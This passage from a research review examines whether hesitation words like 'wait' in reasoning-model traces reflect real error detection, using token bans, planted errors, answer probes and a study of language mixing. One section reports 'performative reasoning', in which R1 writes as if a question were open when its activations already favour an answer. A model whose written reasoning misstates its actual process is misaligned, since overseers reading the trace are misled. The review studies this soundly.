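Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to training. They argue that distilled models depend on the structure of the traces they imitated, whereas reinforcement learning makes a model less dependent on particular words. But the distilled models were also the smallest in this comparison, and a smaller model may be less able to express a check using different words. Phi-4-reasoning-plus kept its accuracy with only 14 billion parameters, which offers some support for the training explanation.

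### Markers and information about the answer

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* that banning words such as "Wait", "Hmm", "So" and "Therefore" significantly harmed performance, while banning the same number of random tokens had little effect.

They chose these words by looking at the models' activations. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. At each token of a trace, Qian and colleagues estimated the mutual information between the model's activations and the activations it produces when it reads the correct answer. Most tokens had low values, with occasional sharp peaks. If Q1 and Q3 are the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of a trace, a token counts as a peak when its value is above

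Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

Peaks made up 0.5% to 4.8% of tokens, depending on the model. When Qian and colleagues converted the activations at these peaks back into words, they mostly got reflective or connecting words such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "So". The peaks were less pronounced in the models that the reasoning models were built from, so training for reasoning may have produced or strengthened them.

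Qian and colleagues support their interpretation with a theorem. Let H be the uncertainty about the answer, and let I be the total information about the answer that the model's activations gather over the trace. The probability p of a wrong answer then satisfies

p ≤ ½ (H − I)

More information lowers the upper bound on the error. However, I includes only the information each token adds to what came before, while the peaks measure each token separately. A peak may therefore repeat earlier information and add nothing to I.

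Qian and colleagues measured the activations from which the model chooses its next token. If these already contain a lot of information about the answer when "Wait" is the likely next word, writing "Wait" cannot have produced that information. Writing it may still help the model use the information, but the peaks do not show this, so the case that the words help depends on the results of banning them.

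The traces in this analysis were also short, averaging between 490 and 512 tokens. This suggests that Qian and colleagues cut them off at 512, but much of the repeated rechecking in a long trace comes after that point.

### Why the results conflict

The results may differ because the studies banned different words. Qian and colleagues banned "So" and "Therefore", which carry an argument forward, whereas Wang and colleagues did not. Banning such words might damage ordinary deduction, so its effects might be weak evidence about hesitation.

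Hwang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, tested the two kinds of words separately. They first compared how likely each word was to start a new paragraph in traces that ended in correct and wrong answers. In R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, "Wait" had an average probability of 15.4% in correct traces and 25.8% in wrong ones. "Alternatively" and "But" were also more likely in wrong traces, while "Therefore", "So" and "Let" were more likely in correct ones. They then banned each kind of word in three models. The scores below are averages over the 2024 AIME, GPQA Diamond and MATH problems.

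| Model | No ban | Words typical of correct traces | Words typical of wrong traces | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.0 | 80.2 | 77.3 | 78.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.7 | 73.2 | 70.1 | 68.0 |
| s1.1-32B | 70.2 | 74.9 | 71.2 | 70.9 |

In the first two models, banning words typical of wrong traces did more harm than banning words typical of correct ones. This may be because a model writes "Wait" more often when its reasoning is going wrong, but the word still helps it recover. Similarly, people who take medicine are ill more often than people who don't, even when the medicine helps.

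These results make the word lists a weaker explanation for the conflict. Banning "Therefore", "So" and several other words lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score by only 0.8 percentage points, so these words were not crucial to it. The smaller models that Qian and colleagues studied may depend on them more.

The findings conflict most directly on QwQ-32B. Wang and colleagues banned 17 words and found almost no change in the model's accuracy, while Hwang and colleagues banned far fewer and found that it fell by 4.6 percentage points. Both bans included "alternatively", and both studies used the 2024 AIME.

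The studies differ in several ways. The words typical of QwQ-32B's wrong traces included "The", which is hard to avoid in English. Wang and colleagues also ran QwQ-32B without its usual chat format, and Hwang and colleagues averaged their results over science questions and a larger set of mathematics problems.

Chance may also account for part of the difference. Hwang and colleagues ran each condition three times and reported no margin of error. Banning "Therefore", "So" and "First" in s1.1-32B raised the score by 4.7 percentage points, a gain that is hard to explain and larger than the loss in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. If that gain is partly due to chance, the loss may be too.

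Training and difficulty probably matter more. Distilled models did worse without the markers in separate experiments by Wang, Hwang and Qian and their colleagues, and in Wang's the losses grew with problem difficulty. The apparent exception is the distilled 7-billion-parameter model that Yu and colleagues tested, which did slightly better on the AIME without its markers. Its responses were limited to 4,096 tokens, so it could attempt only problems with short solutions, where the markers matter least, and it gained whenever the ban let it finish within the limit.

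If this is right, the ban would make the same model worse when the limit is long and the problems are hard. For models trained with reinforcement learning, the evidence favours Wang and colleagues, since three models kept their accuracy in mathematics with most of their hesitation markers gone. None of these results supports the claim that "wait" is indispensable, but a distilled model may recheck its work less well without the word that usually introduces a recheck.

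### Changing the markers in the training data

Banning the markers forces a model to write in a way it never learned. A fairer test would train a model on traces without them and see whether it learns to reason as well as a model trained on traces with them.

Hwang and colleagues partly address this by comparing models trained on different amounts of data. DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on about 800,000 examples, while s1.1-32B, a later version of s1-32B, was trained on about 1,000 of R1's traces. On problems it solved, s1.1-32B produced "wait" about one and a half times as many times before reaching the answer as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did, but each "wait" was less likely to be followed by a large improvement.

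Banning markers did not hurt s1.1-32B either. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the model copied them from its few training examples without learning when to use them. That is plausible, but the two models' training data differs in kind as well as amount. Nobody varied the number of markers while keeping everything else the same.

In *Aha-Flow Distillation*, Wang and Peng (2026) had a DeepSeek model rewrite reasoning traces, replacing each hesitation with a plain statement of the step being taken. "Wait, actually the formula is" became "I'm correcting myself: the formula is", and "Alternatively" became "I'm trying another approach". They told the model to keep every formula, dead end, correction and check in its original order.

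They used these traces in a method called self-distillation. The model being trained attempts a problem. A fixed copy of the same model takes the attempt and a reference trace or solution as input, and computes its own probabilities for each next token in the attempt. Training then moves the first model's probabilities towards the copy's.

Qwen3-8B averaged 59.2% on two sets of competition problems after training with original traces as references, and 59.5% with an equal mix of original and rewritten traces. Each set had 30 problems, and Wang and Peng drew 12 answers per problem, so the difference is two correct answers out of 720. The model scored 54.8% before this training and 60.8% when the references were short solutions instead of traces.

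Wang and Peng got higher scores when they gave the model different instructions for different references. With the same equal mix of traces, this version scored 60.1%. The best result, 61.3%, came from pairing the rewritten traces with an instruction to reason "directly and confidently" and short solutions with an ordinary instruction. These gains come from combining references with instructions, so they cannot be credited to the rewritten markers.

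The comparison between 59.2% and 59.5% suggests that half of the hesitation markers can be removed without harm, but the test was mild. Wang and Peng never trained a model on rewritten traces alone. The trained model also never imitated the traces directly, and its training attempts were at most 1,024 tokens long. Wang and Peng do not report how often it wrote "wait" after training.

### Traces without meaning

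Rewriting "Wait" as "I'm correcting myself" changes the wording but keeps the meaning. Some experiments instead keep a trace's form but destroy its connection to the problem. Kambhampati and colleagues draw on such experiments to argue that readers should not look for meaning in a trace.

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly and colleagues trained small models to find paths through mazes. Each training example normally contained a maze, a record of a search for a path through it, and the path itself. For one set of models, they replaced each search record with one from an unrelated maze. These models found correct paths about as well as those trained on the right records.

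A model can learn to answer correctly after writing text irrelevant to the question. It might use the extra tokens for computation, or learn to ignore their content.

It is less clear what this means for a model like R1. The maze models learned only mazes, so their training gave the words of a search record no other meaning. R1 had learned from human text, in which a correction usually relates to the mistake before it.

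The tasks differ too. A maze model sees the whole maze before it starts, and may be able to do most of the computation needed to find a path in its activations. In a long algebra problem, the model writes down intermediate results and uses them many lines later. If it derives x = 7 and then substitutes 7 into another equation, replacing that line with one from an unrelated problem would probably ruin the answer. A small model's success with irrelevant traces therefore does not show that R1 could do without relevant ones.

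## Whether "wait" marks a real change of mind

Banning "wait" tests whether a model can do without the word, but not what the word indicates when the model writes it. A reader who sees "wait" in a trace might conclude that the last step was wrong, that the model is about to drop its current answer, or that it is about to fix a mistake. Researchers can test each conclusion by checking whether the word appears more often when that conclusion is true.

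A change of mind here means a change in the answer the model is most likely to give. Researchers measure it by making the model answer before it finishes reasoning, or by using a probe to read the likely answer from its activations.

### After a wrong step

For each problem, Kou and colleagues prepared two beginnings of a solution, one correct and the other identical except for one arithmetic error. They let the model continue each version and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. Any consistent difference in how often the word appeared must therefore be due to the error.

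The hit rate is the share of faulty beginnings after which the model wrote "wait". The false-alarm rate is the share of correct beginnings after which it did. Kou and colleagues combined the two rates into two standard measures from signal detection theory, the statistics of telling a signal from noise:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. d′ is 0 when "wait" is equally likely after errors and correct steps, and it grows as the word becomes relatively more likely after errors. The second measure, c, is high when the model rarely writes "wait" and falls as the model writes it more often.

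Before reinforcement learning, the OLMo-3 base model wrote "wait" after 47.1% of the faulty beginnings and 19.9% of the correct ones. After zero-RL, the rates were 73.7% and 25.4%. The model had become better at distinguishing faulty beginnings from correct ones, as d′ rose from 0.77 to 1.29. It had also become more likely to write "wait" after either, and its bias against doing so, measured by c, fell from 0.46 to 0.01.

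How much a reader can infer from "wait" depends on how common errors are. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 steps are wrong. At these rates, the base model writes "wait" after about 47 of the wrong steps and 179 of the correct ones, so a step followed by "wait" is wrong about 21% of the time. After training, the model writes it after 74 wrong steps and 229 correct ones, and the chance of an error is about 24%. In both cases, a step followed by "wait" is more than twice as likely to be wrong as the average step, but about three in four such steps are still correct.

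The absence of "wait" also became more informative after training. When the word does not appear, the chance of an error falls from 10% to about 7% in the base model and to about 4% in the trained model.

Kou and colleagues also counted a longer list of markers, including "hmm", "actually" and "but", and tested models that were fine-tuned before reinforcement learning. The table shows each measure before and after reinforcement learning.

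| Model and words counted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B, zero-RL, "wait" only | 0.77 → 1.29 | 0.46 → 0.01 |
| OLMo-3 7B, zero-RL, any marker | 0.57 → 1.09 | 0.11 → −0.24 |
| OLMo-3 7B, fine-tuned first, any marker | 0.82 → 1.02 | −0.14 → −0.19 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B, fine-tuned first, any marker | 0.97 → 0.86 | −0.20 → −0.05 |

"Wait" separates errors from correct steps better than the longer word list does, probably because words like "but" have many other uses. Reinforcement learning changed the fine-tuned models much less, perhaps because they had already learned from their training traces when to write these words. A "wait" is therefore stronger evidence of an error in some models than in others, and Kou and colleagues recommend measuring how strong that evidence is for each version of a model.

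The test covers only arithmetic errors that the researchers planted. A model may be less likely to correct its own mistakes, because those were likely enough for it to generate in the first place. Essential AI's experiments with OLMo-2 are consistent with this, as the models recovered from planted errors in more of the tests than from their own. The hit rate for natural mistakes may therefore be well below 73.7%.

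### Before and after the answer settles

A model can write "wait" after a correct step because it has not yet decided on an answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested whether such words mean the model is still undecided. They used three open models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B, on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions.

They cut each trace off after every sentence in turn, closed the reasoning and made the model answer immediately. This gave them the model's answer at each point and its confidence in that answer. If pᵢ is the confidence after sentence i, the change due to that sentence is

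Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

They called the sentence with the largest increase in confidence the commitment boundary. Confidence tended to rise suddenly rather than gradually. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

The boundary usually came well before the end of the trace. On average, gemma-4-26B reached it after 13% to 23% of its tokens, depending on the test, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. R1's robe trace is similar, with an early total followed by a long recheck.

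Scalena and colleagues then counted sentences with a marker such as "wait", "but" or "check" among their first three words. The share of such sentences was similar before and after the boundary, and no marker became consistently more or less common across all three models. A reader therefore cannot tell from "wait" whether the model is still choosing between answers or has already settled on one.

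They call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the model's choice of answer without affecting it. To test this, they changed some numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces by up to 5 in either direction and made the model answer again. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same.

| Numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
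| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison may understate the importance of the later text. When the researchers changed text after the boundary, the model could still read all the earlier text, which was enough to produce the answer by itself. When they changed text before the boundary, they also removed everything after it, so the model had no intact text to rely on. Even with the earlier text intact, changing half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the model evidently still used the later text to some extent.

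The position of the boundary also depends on how the trace ends. If a late check had overturned the answer, confidence would probably have risen most after that check, and the boundary would have been there instead. The checks after the boundary mostly left the answer unchanged, but this is partly a result of how the boundary is defined. Some of them may have been real tests that the answer passed. Scalena and colleagues warn against calling the later text useless, since it could help with follow-up questions or with the model's confidence.

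Models did switch answers before the boundary. In many of its MATH-500 traces, gpt-oss-20b first favoured one answer, with an average probability of 0.69, and later switched to another. These traces averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. Separate attempts at the same problem also tended to pass through the same wrong answers, so the early answers were probably more than random fluctuations.

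Scalena and colleagues did not check whether "wait" was especially common where the model switched answers. If the model also used the word for routine rechecking, it could appear at most switches and still be equally common on both sides of the boundary. Checking this would require counting markers in the few sentences around each switch.

### Confidence read from activations

Making a model answer early may push it into a choice it had not yet made. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, avoided this by training a probe to predict which of four options a model would finally choose, using the activations from the start of a trace up to a given point. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, and on GPQA Diamond.

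The probe, which combines information from many tokens, correctly predicted R1's choice on the exam questions about 88% of the time, averaged over all points in the trace. A simpler probe that used one token at a time was correct 32% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. The information about the favoured answer is therefore spread over the trace instead of being present in every token.

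On a history question about the term "New World Order", the probe predicted R1's answer from the model's activations with more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began. R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading did not change. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, because R1 writes as if the question were open when its activations already favour one answer.

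In another trace, R1 appears to really change its mind. The question is what a line of code prints in Python 3, but the line uses Python 2 syntax. R1 first favours the answer that would be right for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rises to 90%. At step 38, R1 considers the difference between the versions and corrects itself, and the probe's prediction changes at about the same time.

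To see which kind of trace was typical, Boppana and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash label turning points, such as corrections, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. They then singled out traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. For R1, these made up 215 of the 522 traces on the exam questions and had 2.0 turning points per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the other traces. For gpt-oss-120b, the rates were 5.3 and 9.6.

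So turning points are about twice as common when the model is not confident throughout. The paper's abstract goes further and says they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The figures do not support this. Across all of R1's traces, the rate was 3.8 per 100 steps. If a share h of all steps belongs to the confident traces, then

2.0 × h + 4.5 × (1 − h) = 3.8

which gives h = 0.28. The less confident traces therefore contain about 72% of the steps and 85% of the turning points. This is a real difference, but about one turning point in seven still comes from a trace in which the probe was confident from start to finish.

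A trace can be classed as less confident without containing a large shift in belief, for example if the probe's confidence stays at 70% throughout. Comparing whole traces can therefore show that turning points are more common in less confident traces, but not that they occur when the favoured answer changes.

Boppana and colleagues separately tested whether turning points were more common in the ten steps after a shift than in other ten-step stretches. They defined a shift as a change of 20% in the probability of the leading answer from one step to the next. On the exam questions, R1's reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift, but on GPQA Diamond they were not. In gpt-oss-120b, turning points seemed to come before shifts instead of after them.

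These results changed substantially with the size of the window and the threshold for a shift, and Boppana and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent link in timing. The test is also crude. Reconsiderations make up about 3.3% of the steps in R1's less confident traces, so a ten-step window would contain at least one about 28% of the time even if they occurred at random. On GPQA Diamond, the probe predicted R1's answer correctly only 68% of the time, so some apparent shifts may have been probe errors.

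### Why the two findings are compatible

The two findings can both be true because they rest on different comparisons. Scalena and colleagues compared parts of the same trace and found hesitation markers where the answer was already settled. Boppana and colleagues concluded that turning points reflect real uncertainty, but their clearest result compares different traces. A model could write "wait" more often on questions where it is uncertain and keep writing it after it has settled on an answer. When Boppana and colleagues looked within traces, they found no reliable link either.

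The studies also selected different traces. Scalena and colleagues left out problems that the model could answer correctly without reasoning. This rule would have excluded many of the confident traces that Boppana and colleagues used for comparison, making the difference between easy and uncertain questions harder to see.

The two studies also counted different things. Scalena and colleagues counted words, so "Wait, let me double-check" was a marker whatever came next. Boppana and colleagues told Gemini to be conservative and label only genuine changes of course. If Gemini did this well, their results concern reconsideration itself and are less informative about a "wait" with no change of course after it. But they also gave Gemini "Wait," and "Hmm" as examples of what to look for, so it may have labeled some passages because of those words alone.

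Labels assigned by a language model can be badly wrong. Kou and colleagues had a panel of experts label 60 sentences from two versions of OLMo-3, one from before reinforcement learning and one from late in it. By the panel's labels, the share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. A small Qwen model's labels for the same sentences showed a fall, from 26.0% to 12.9%. Labels from gpt-oss-20b were much closer to the panel's. Gemini 2.5 Flash may also be accurate, but its labels need a similar comparison with human judgement before they can be used to settle a question about timing.

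The most cautious reading that fits both studies is that frequent use of "wait" in a trace suggests that the model was uncertain about the question, but any single "wait" is weak evidence that the model is changing its answer at that point.

### Corrections that succeed

Even a real change of mind is useful only if the new answer is better. In a much larger study, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for mid-trace changes of strategy in more than a million traces. The traces covered three kinds of task, and some came from hundreds of model versions saved during training.

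Such changes were rare, did not become more common with training and seldom improved accuracy. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the changes are symptoms of unstable behaviour, not a built-in way for models to correct themselves. These findings count against the popular account of the "aha moment", in which training teaches a model to detect that its approach is failing and find a better one.

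It is weaker evidence about small corrections. A model that adds two numbers wrongly, writes "Wait" and then adds them correctly has fixed a mistake without changing its strategy. Models may do this often even if they rarely change their whole approach.

When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro artificially triggered a change of strategy while the model was very uncertain, accuracy also reliably improved. As with inserting "Wait", reconsidering is more likely to help when the model is often wrong, because there are fewer right answers to spoil. Reconsidering can therefore help when researchers choose the time, as they did here, but do no good on average when left to the model, which does it at the wrong times.

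*First Try Matters* (2025) measures more directly whether rechecking helps. It identifies each candidate answer in the traces of eight models, compares the accuracy of the first candidate with that of the final answer, and concludes that the first candidate matters most. Kou and colleagues summarise this line of research as finding that reflections after an answer mostly confirm it.

Checks can be useful even if they usually confirm the first answer. If a model's first answers are right 85% of the time, a perfect checker would confirm 85% of them. The value of the checks depends on how many of the other 15% they correct and how many right answers they spoil. Comparing first and final accuracy measures only the net effect, so a small difference could mean that the checks change few answers or that they spoil about as many as they correct.

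*First Try Matters* also reports that the models reflected more on easier problems than on harder ones. On MATH-500, they reached a first candidate answer early and then went over it repeatedly. On the harder AIME problems, they spent more of the trace reaching a first candidate and produced fewer candidates. Their checking was poorly matched to difficulty, because they did less of it where their first answers were more likely to be wrong.

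### How difficulty distorts the comparison

The simplest way to test whether "wait" helps is to compare the accuracy of answers with and without it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* made this kind of comparison and found that R1-Zero's self-reflection was not necessarily associated with higher accuracy, though this does not mean that reflection does nothing.

Differences in problem difficulty can hide the benefit of writing "wait". In the invented example below, half the problems are easy and half are hard. "Wait" raises accuracy by 5 percentage points on both kinds, but the model writes it mostly on the hard ones.

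| | Easy problems | Hard problems | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers with "wait" | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Accuracy without "wait" | 90% | 30% | 78% |
| Accuracy with "wait" | 95% | 35% | 47% |

Overall, answers with "wait" are right 47% of the time, compared with 78% for answers without it, even though the word helps on every kind of problem. The last column mainly reflects which problems the model found hard.

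Some models write "wait" more often on hard problems and others on easy ones, so the distortion can go either way. In Kou and colleagues' measurements, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output wrote "wait" 3.4 times per 1,000 tokens on GSM8K and 4.8 times on the harder 2024 AIME. The version of OLMo-3 trained with zero-RL wrote it much more often on GSM8K than on AIME. For such a model, a simple comparison could make "wait" look helpful because it appears more often on easy problems.

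The choice of measure matters too. Hard problems usually lead to longer traces, which can contain more markers in total even at a lower rate. *First Try Matters* counts candidate answers, so it misses any "wait" before the first candidate, and on hard problems a large part of the trace comes before that point.

Comparing several attempts at the same problem controls for difficulty, but the model may still write "wait" mostly in attempts that have already gone wrong, as Hwang and colleagues' results suggest.

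The test with planted errors avoids both problems, because the researchers decide which solutions contain a mistake. This makes it the best evidence that models write "wait" in response to errors. But Kou and colleagues recorded only whether a marker appeared, so the test does not show whether the model then fixed the error. A useful next experiment would have a model continue from the same planted error with and without a ban on "wait", and compare how often it reaches the right answer.

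### What leads a model to write "wait"

If "wait" tends to appear near errors, the model may have detected the error first and then written the word. Alternatively, the word may come first and make the model look for an error. Kou and colleagues set out three accounts of what reinforcement learning could do to the word:

- It could make "wait" an honest report, which the model writes because it has detected a problem.
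- It could make it an operator, their term for a word that prompts a recheck whether or not anything is wrong.
- It could make it a ritual, which training has reinforced by accident and which has no effect on what follows.

Inserting "wait" after a correct step should help to show whether the word is an honest report, a ritual or an operator. An operator would make the model reconsider the step. An honest report would have little effect because there is nothing to report, and a ritual would also have little effect. Kou and colleagues chose places where OLMo-3 had just written a correct step and would have carried on, and inserted one of several openings. A small Qwen model then judged whether the continuation revised the step.

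| Inserted text | Revisions by the base model | Revisions after zero-RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 6.7% |
| "Next," | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| "Okay," | 4.4% | 5.4% |
| "Hmm," | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| "Wait," | 11.7% | 20.8% |
| "Hold on," | 13.3% | 21.3% |

These figures suggest that "wait" partly causes the revision that follows it, and more so after training. "Hold on" has about the same effect, so the model is responding to a type of expression rather than to one word. By the same judge's ratings, the effect was even larger in the Qwen2.5-32B base model, which hardly ever writes "wait" itself. Inserting "Wait," instead of "Next," raised that model's share of revisions by 36 percentage points. A model can evidently learn what usually follows "wait" without learning to write the word often.

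However, the judge was unreliable. It found only about a quarter of the revisions that the expert panel found in 40 of the continuations. The effect of "Wait," in the trained OLMo-3 was 15 percentage points according to the first judge, but 6 according to a second. An automatic search for changed numbers found no effect, but another model checked 50 of the changes flagged by the search and found that only 5 were real. Kou and colleagues therefore call the experiment inconclusive.

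The order of events inside the model could also help show whether "wait" reports a change of mind or causes one. The word would look more like a report if the probe's reading usually shifted before it, and more like a cause if the reading shifted afterwards. Boppana and colleagues found some signs that the shift came before "wait" in R1 and after it in gpt-oss-120b, but neither pattern was stable enough to rely on.

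Another approach is to look for the internal state that produces the word. Researchers look for a direction (a fixed pattern of numbers) in the model's activations, then strengthen it while the model runs to see whether its behaviour changes. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of analysis to backtracking in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They argue that training for reasoning reuses something the base model already represents. This would fit the evidence that models inherit "wait". Later training would then connect the word to a distinction the base model could already make.

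According to Kou and colleagues' summary, Yang and colleagues explain "aha" as a human-like tone combined with adaptive uncertainty. These are different targets for a probe, since a direction that makes a model sound more human might often produce "wait" without making the model better at noticing mistakes. To count as a sign of error detection, a direction would have to be more active after a planted error than after the same step done correctly.

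## Why reasoning traces mix languages

Some reasoning models switch between human languages while they work on a problem. As with "wait", some researchers call this a strategy that helps the model reason, while others see a habit left by the training data. Language mixing is a useful test for any theory that explains the style of a trace by its effect on readers, because it makes a trace harder to read and DeepSeek trained R1 to avoid it.

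### A trace in two languages

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) includes a trace from QwQ-32B-Preview, the model whose card warned of unexpected language switches. The problem, written in Chinese, is to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates, which are a distance from the origin and an angle. The trace begins in Chinese but uses the English word "undefined" for the division that makes the usual formula fail when x is 0. The next line restates the problem in English, the one after it returns to Chinese, and the trace keeps switching until it reaches the correct answer, a distance of 3 and an angle of π/2.

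Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025), in *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*, studied a different pattern of language mixing in the s1 models, which learned to reason from 1,000 English traces. The table compares a phrase from an s1 trace on the Japanese version of the robe problem with two switches by QwQ.

| Kind of switch | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Within a sentence | "因为除法会undefined" | A Chinese clause meaning "because the division becomes" ends with an English word |
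| Between sentences | "given point is (0,3), so x=0 and y=3", then "首先计算r" | A Chinese sentence meaning "First calculate r" follows an English one |
| Quoting a foreign phrase and reasoning about it | "白色の繊維をその半分用いる", then "which is white fibers the half amount" | An English trace quotes the Japanese question and interprets it |

Yong and colleagues call the last kind quote-and-think. For questions in Japanese, Russian, Thai and Chinese, at least 92.5% of the sentences in s1's traces were entirely in English, and most of the others quoted the question. In the robe trace, s1 also generates a different Japanese wording, followed by a remark that it would change the answer. Quoting is useful here because the solution depends on the question's exact wording. Yong and colleagues attribute the pattern to s1's English training data, in which the reasoning quotes phrases from English questions in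 the same way.

QwQ's switches are more varied. The most common are short phrases. English terms such as "polynomial long division" also appear in Chinese sentences, and sometimes a trace changes language completely when the model is stuck. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be a way to "clear its mind", but they add that the model often still fails to solve the problem.

English hesitation markers also appear in Chinese traces. In one sentence, "wait a minute" is followed by a Chinese clause meaning that the conclusion needs confirming. In a triangle problem, QwQ labels side AC as a, although by convention it is b because it is opposite angle B. The model then switches from Chinese to English to correct the mistake, writing "Wait, no, in standard notation" and listing the right labels before returning to Chinese. Li and colleagues suggest that such phrases may come from fine-tuning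 data, or that the model's cues for reflection do not match well across languages.

### DeepSeek's explanation and remedy

*DeepSeek-R1* suggests that R1-Zero mixed languages because its base model had learned mostly from Chinese and English text. DeepSeek's questions for reinforcement learning were also in Chinese or English. R1-Zero's reward depended only on the answer and the format, so a correct trace in two languages received the same reward as a correct trace in one. Like a hesitation marker, mixing could therefore persist in training even if it contributed nothing.

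DeepSeek worked against language mixing at several stages of R1's training. It filtered mixed traces out of the fine-tuning data and told a language model to translate the reasoning into the language of the question. When preparing the later set of about 800,000 examples, it also discarded traces with long paragraphs or blocks of code, because the output was sometimes "chaotic and difficult to read". R1's style is readable partly because of this filtering.

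During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek added a language consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

If 20 of the 400 words in a trace for a Chinese question are English, the language reward is 380/400, or 0.95. DeepSeek added this directly to the rest of the reward. A wrong answer in perfect Chinese still earns much less than a correct answer in mixed language, because accuracy is worth a full point.

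The language reward can matter more than its size suggests, because the training procedure compares attempts at the same question. Suppose all 16 attempts are correct, with 8 entirely in Chinese and 8 containing 5% English. Without the language reward, all 16 earn the same and the question gives the model nothing to learn from. With it, the average language reward is 0.975 and the standard deviation is 0.025. The advantages are

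(1.00 − 0.975) / 0.025 = 1 and (0.95 − 0.975) / 0.025 = −1

On questions the model always solves, a few English words determine whether training makes an attempt more or less likely, because the language reward is the only reward that has an effect.

DeepSeek tested this reward by training R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with and without it. The model's language consistency gradually deteriorated without the reward and stayed stable with it. With the reward, performance was about the same in mathematics and slightly lower in coding. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer traces they can read.

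This experiment is weak evidence that mixing languages helps models reason, though later papers often cite it for that claim. It used only one small model, and performance in mathematics did not drop. The drop in coding performance could have another cause. A Chinese discussion of a program naturally contains English words, so a reward that discourages them may make it harder to write about code, even if switching languages does not help the reasoning.

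### Whether reinforcement learning causes mixing

Li and colleagues argue that the critical stage for language mixing is reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. They tested models from successive training stages on the MATH-500 problems in Chinese, at temperature 0, and counted switches between Chinese and English, without counting formulas as English.

| Model | Answers with a switch | Switches per answer | Text not in Chinese |
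|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (base model) | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat model) | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

The ordinary assistants mix languages least, probably because their developers trained them on responses in one language. QwQ and R1 mix more. When the questions were in English, hardly any of these models switched, and even QwQ-32B-Preview did so in only 0.6% of its answers. The models mostly switch from Chinese to English.

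R1-Zero fits the argument poorly. As the only zero-RL model in the table, it should show the effect most clearly, but it switched languages in fewer answers than R1, even though R1's training included the language consistency reward. Li and colleagues suggest that their use of temperature 0 may explain the difference from DeepSeek's account. In the last column, however, R1-Zero's share of text in another language is about twice R1's. R1-Zero probably changed language for longer passages, while R1 inserted many single words.

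In a second test, Li and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model through further reinforcement learning on English problems. At the start, 25% of its responses mixed languages, and these scored 0.44 on average, compared with 0.28 for the others. By step 1,800, every response was mixed. The researchers conclude that the training favoured mixed responses because these scored higher.

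This explains only part of the rise. At step 1,200, responses in one language scored higher than mixed ones (0.61 against 0.56), yet they had disappeared by the next measurement. Few of them remained at step 1,200, so the difference may be chance. And if mixed responses were better for some other reason, training would have spread the mixing along with whatever made them better.

Li and colleagues call the claim about reinforcement learning preliminary. Most of their reasoning models also went through other kinds of training, and they had no versions that differed only in reinforcement learning. The base model's 14.8% means that some of the mixing was there before reinforcement learning.

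### Forcing a model to use one language

To test whether mixing helps, Li and colleagues extended the token ban described earlier to a whole language, preventing QwQ-32B-Preview from writing any English words in its answers to Chinese questions. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to 85.0%, a difference of 28 questions out of 500. If the ban had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 600 experiments.

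The ban clearly lowered performance, but we don't know exactly why. It prevents the model from writing "undefined" and "Cauchy" whenever it otherwise would have. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such a restriction may lower performance by itself. Banning an equally common set of Chinese words would show how much of the loss comes from the restriction itself.

The result reversed on 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Gaokao, the Chinese college entrance examination, where the model did better when it could write only Chinese. Li and colleagues point out that problems of this type probably appear mostly in Chinese in the training data, so switching to English takes the model away from its stronger language. They conclude that mixing can help but that QwQ does not always do it at the right time. This is a reasonable interpretation, but switching to English even where Chinese works better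 looks as much like habit as strategy.

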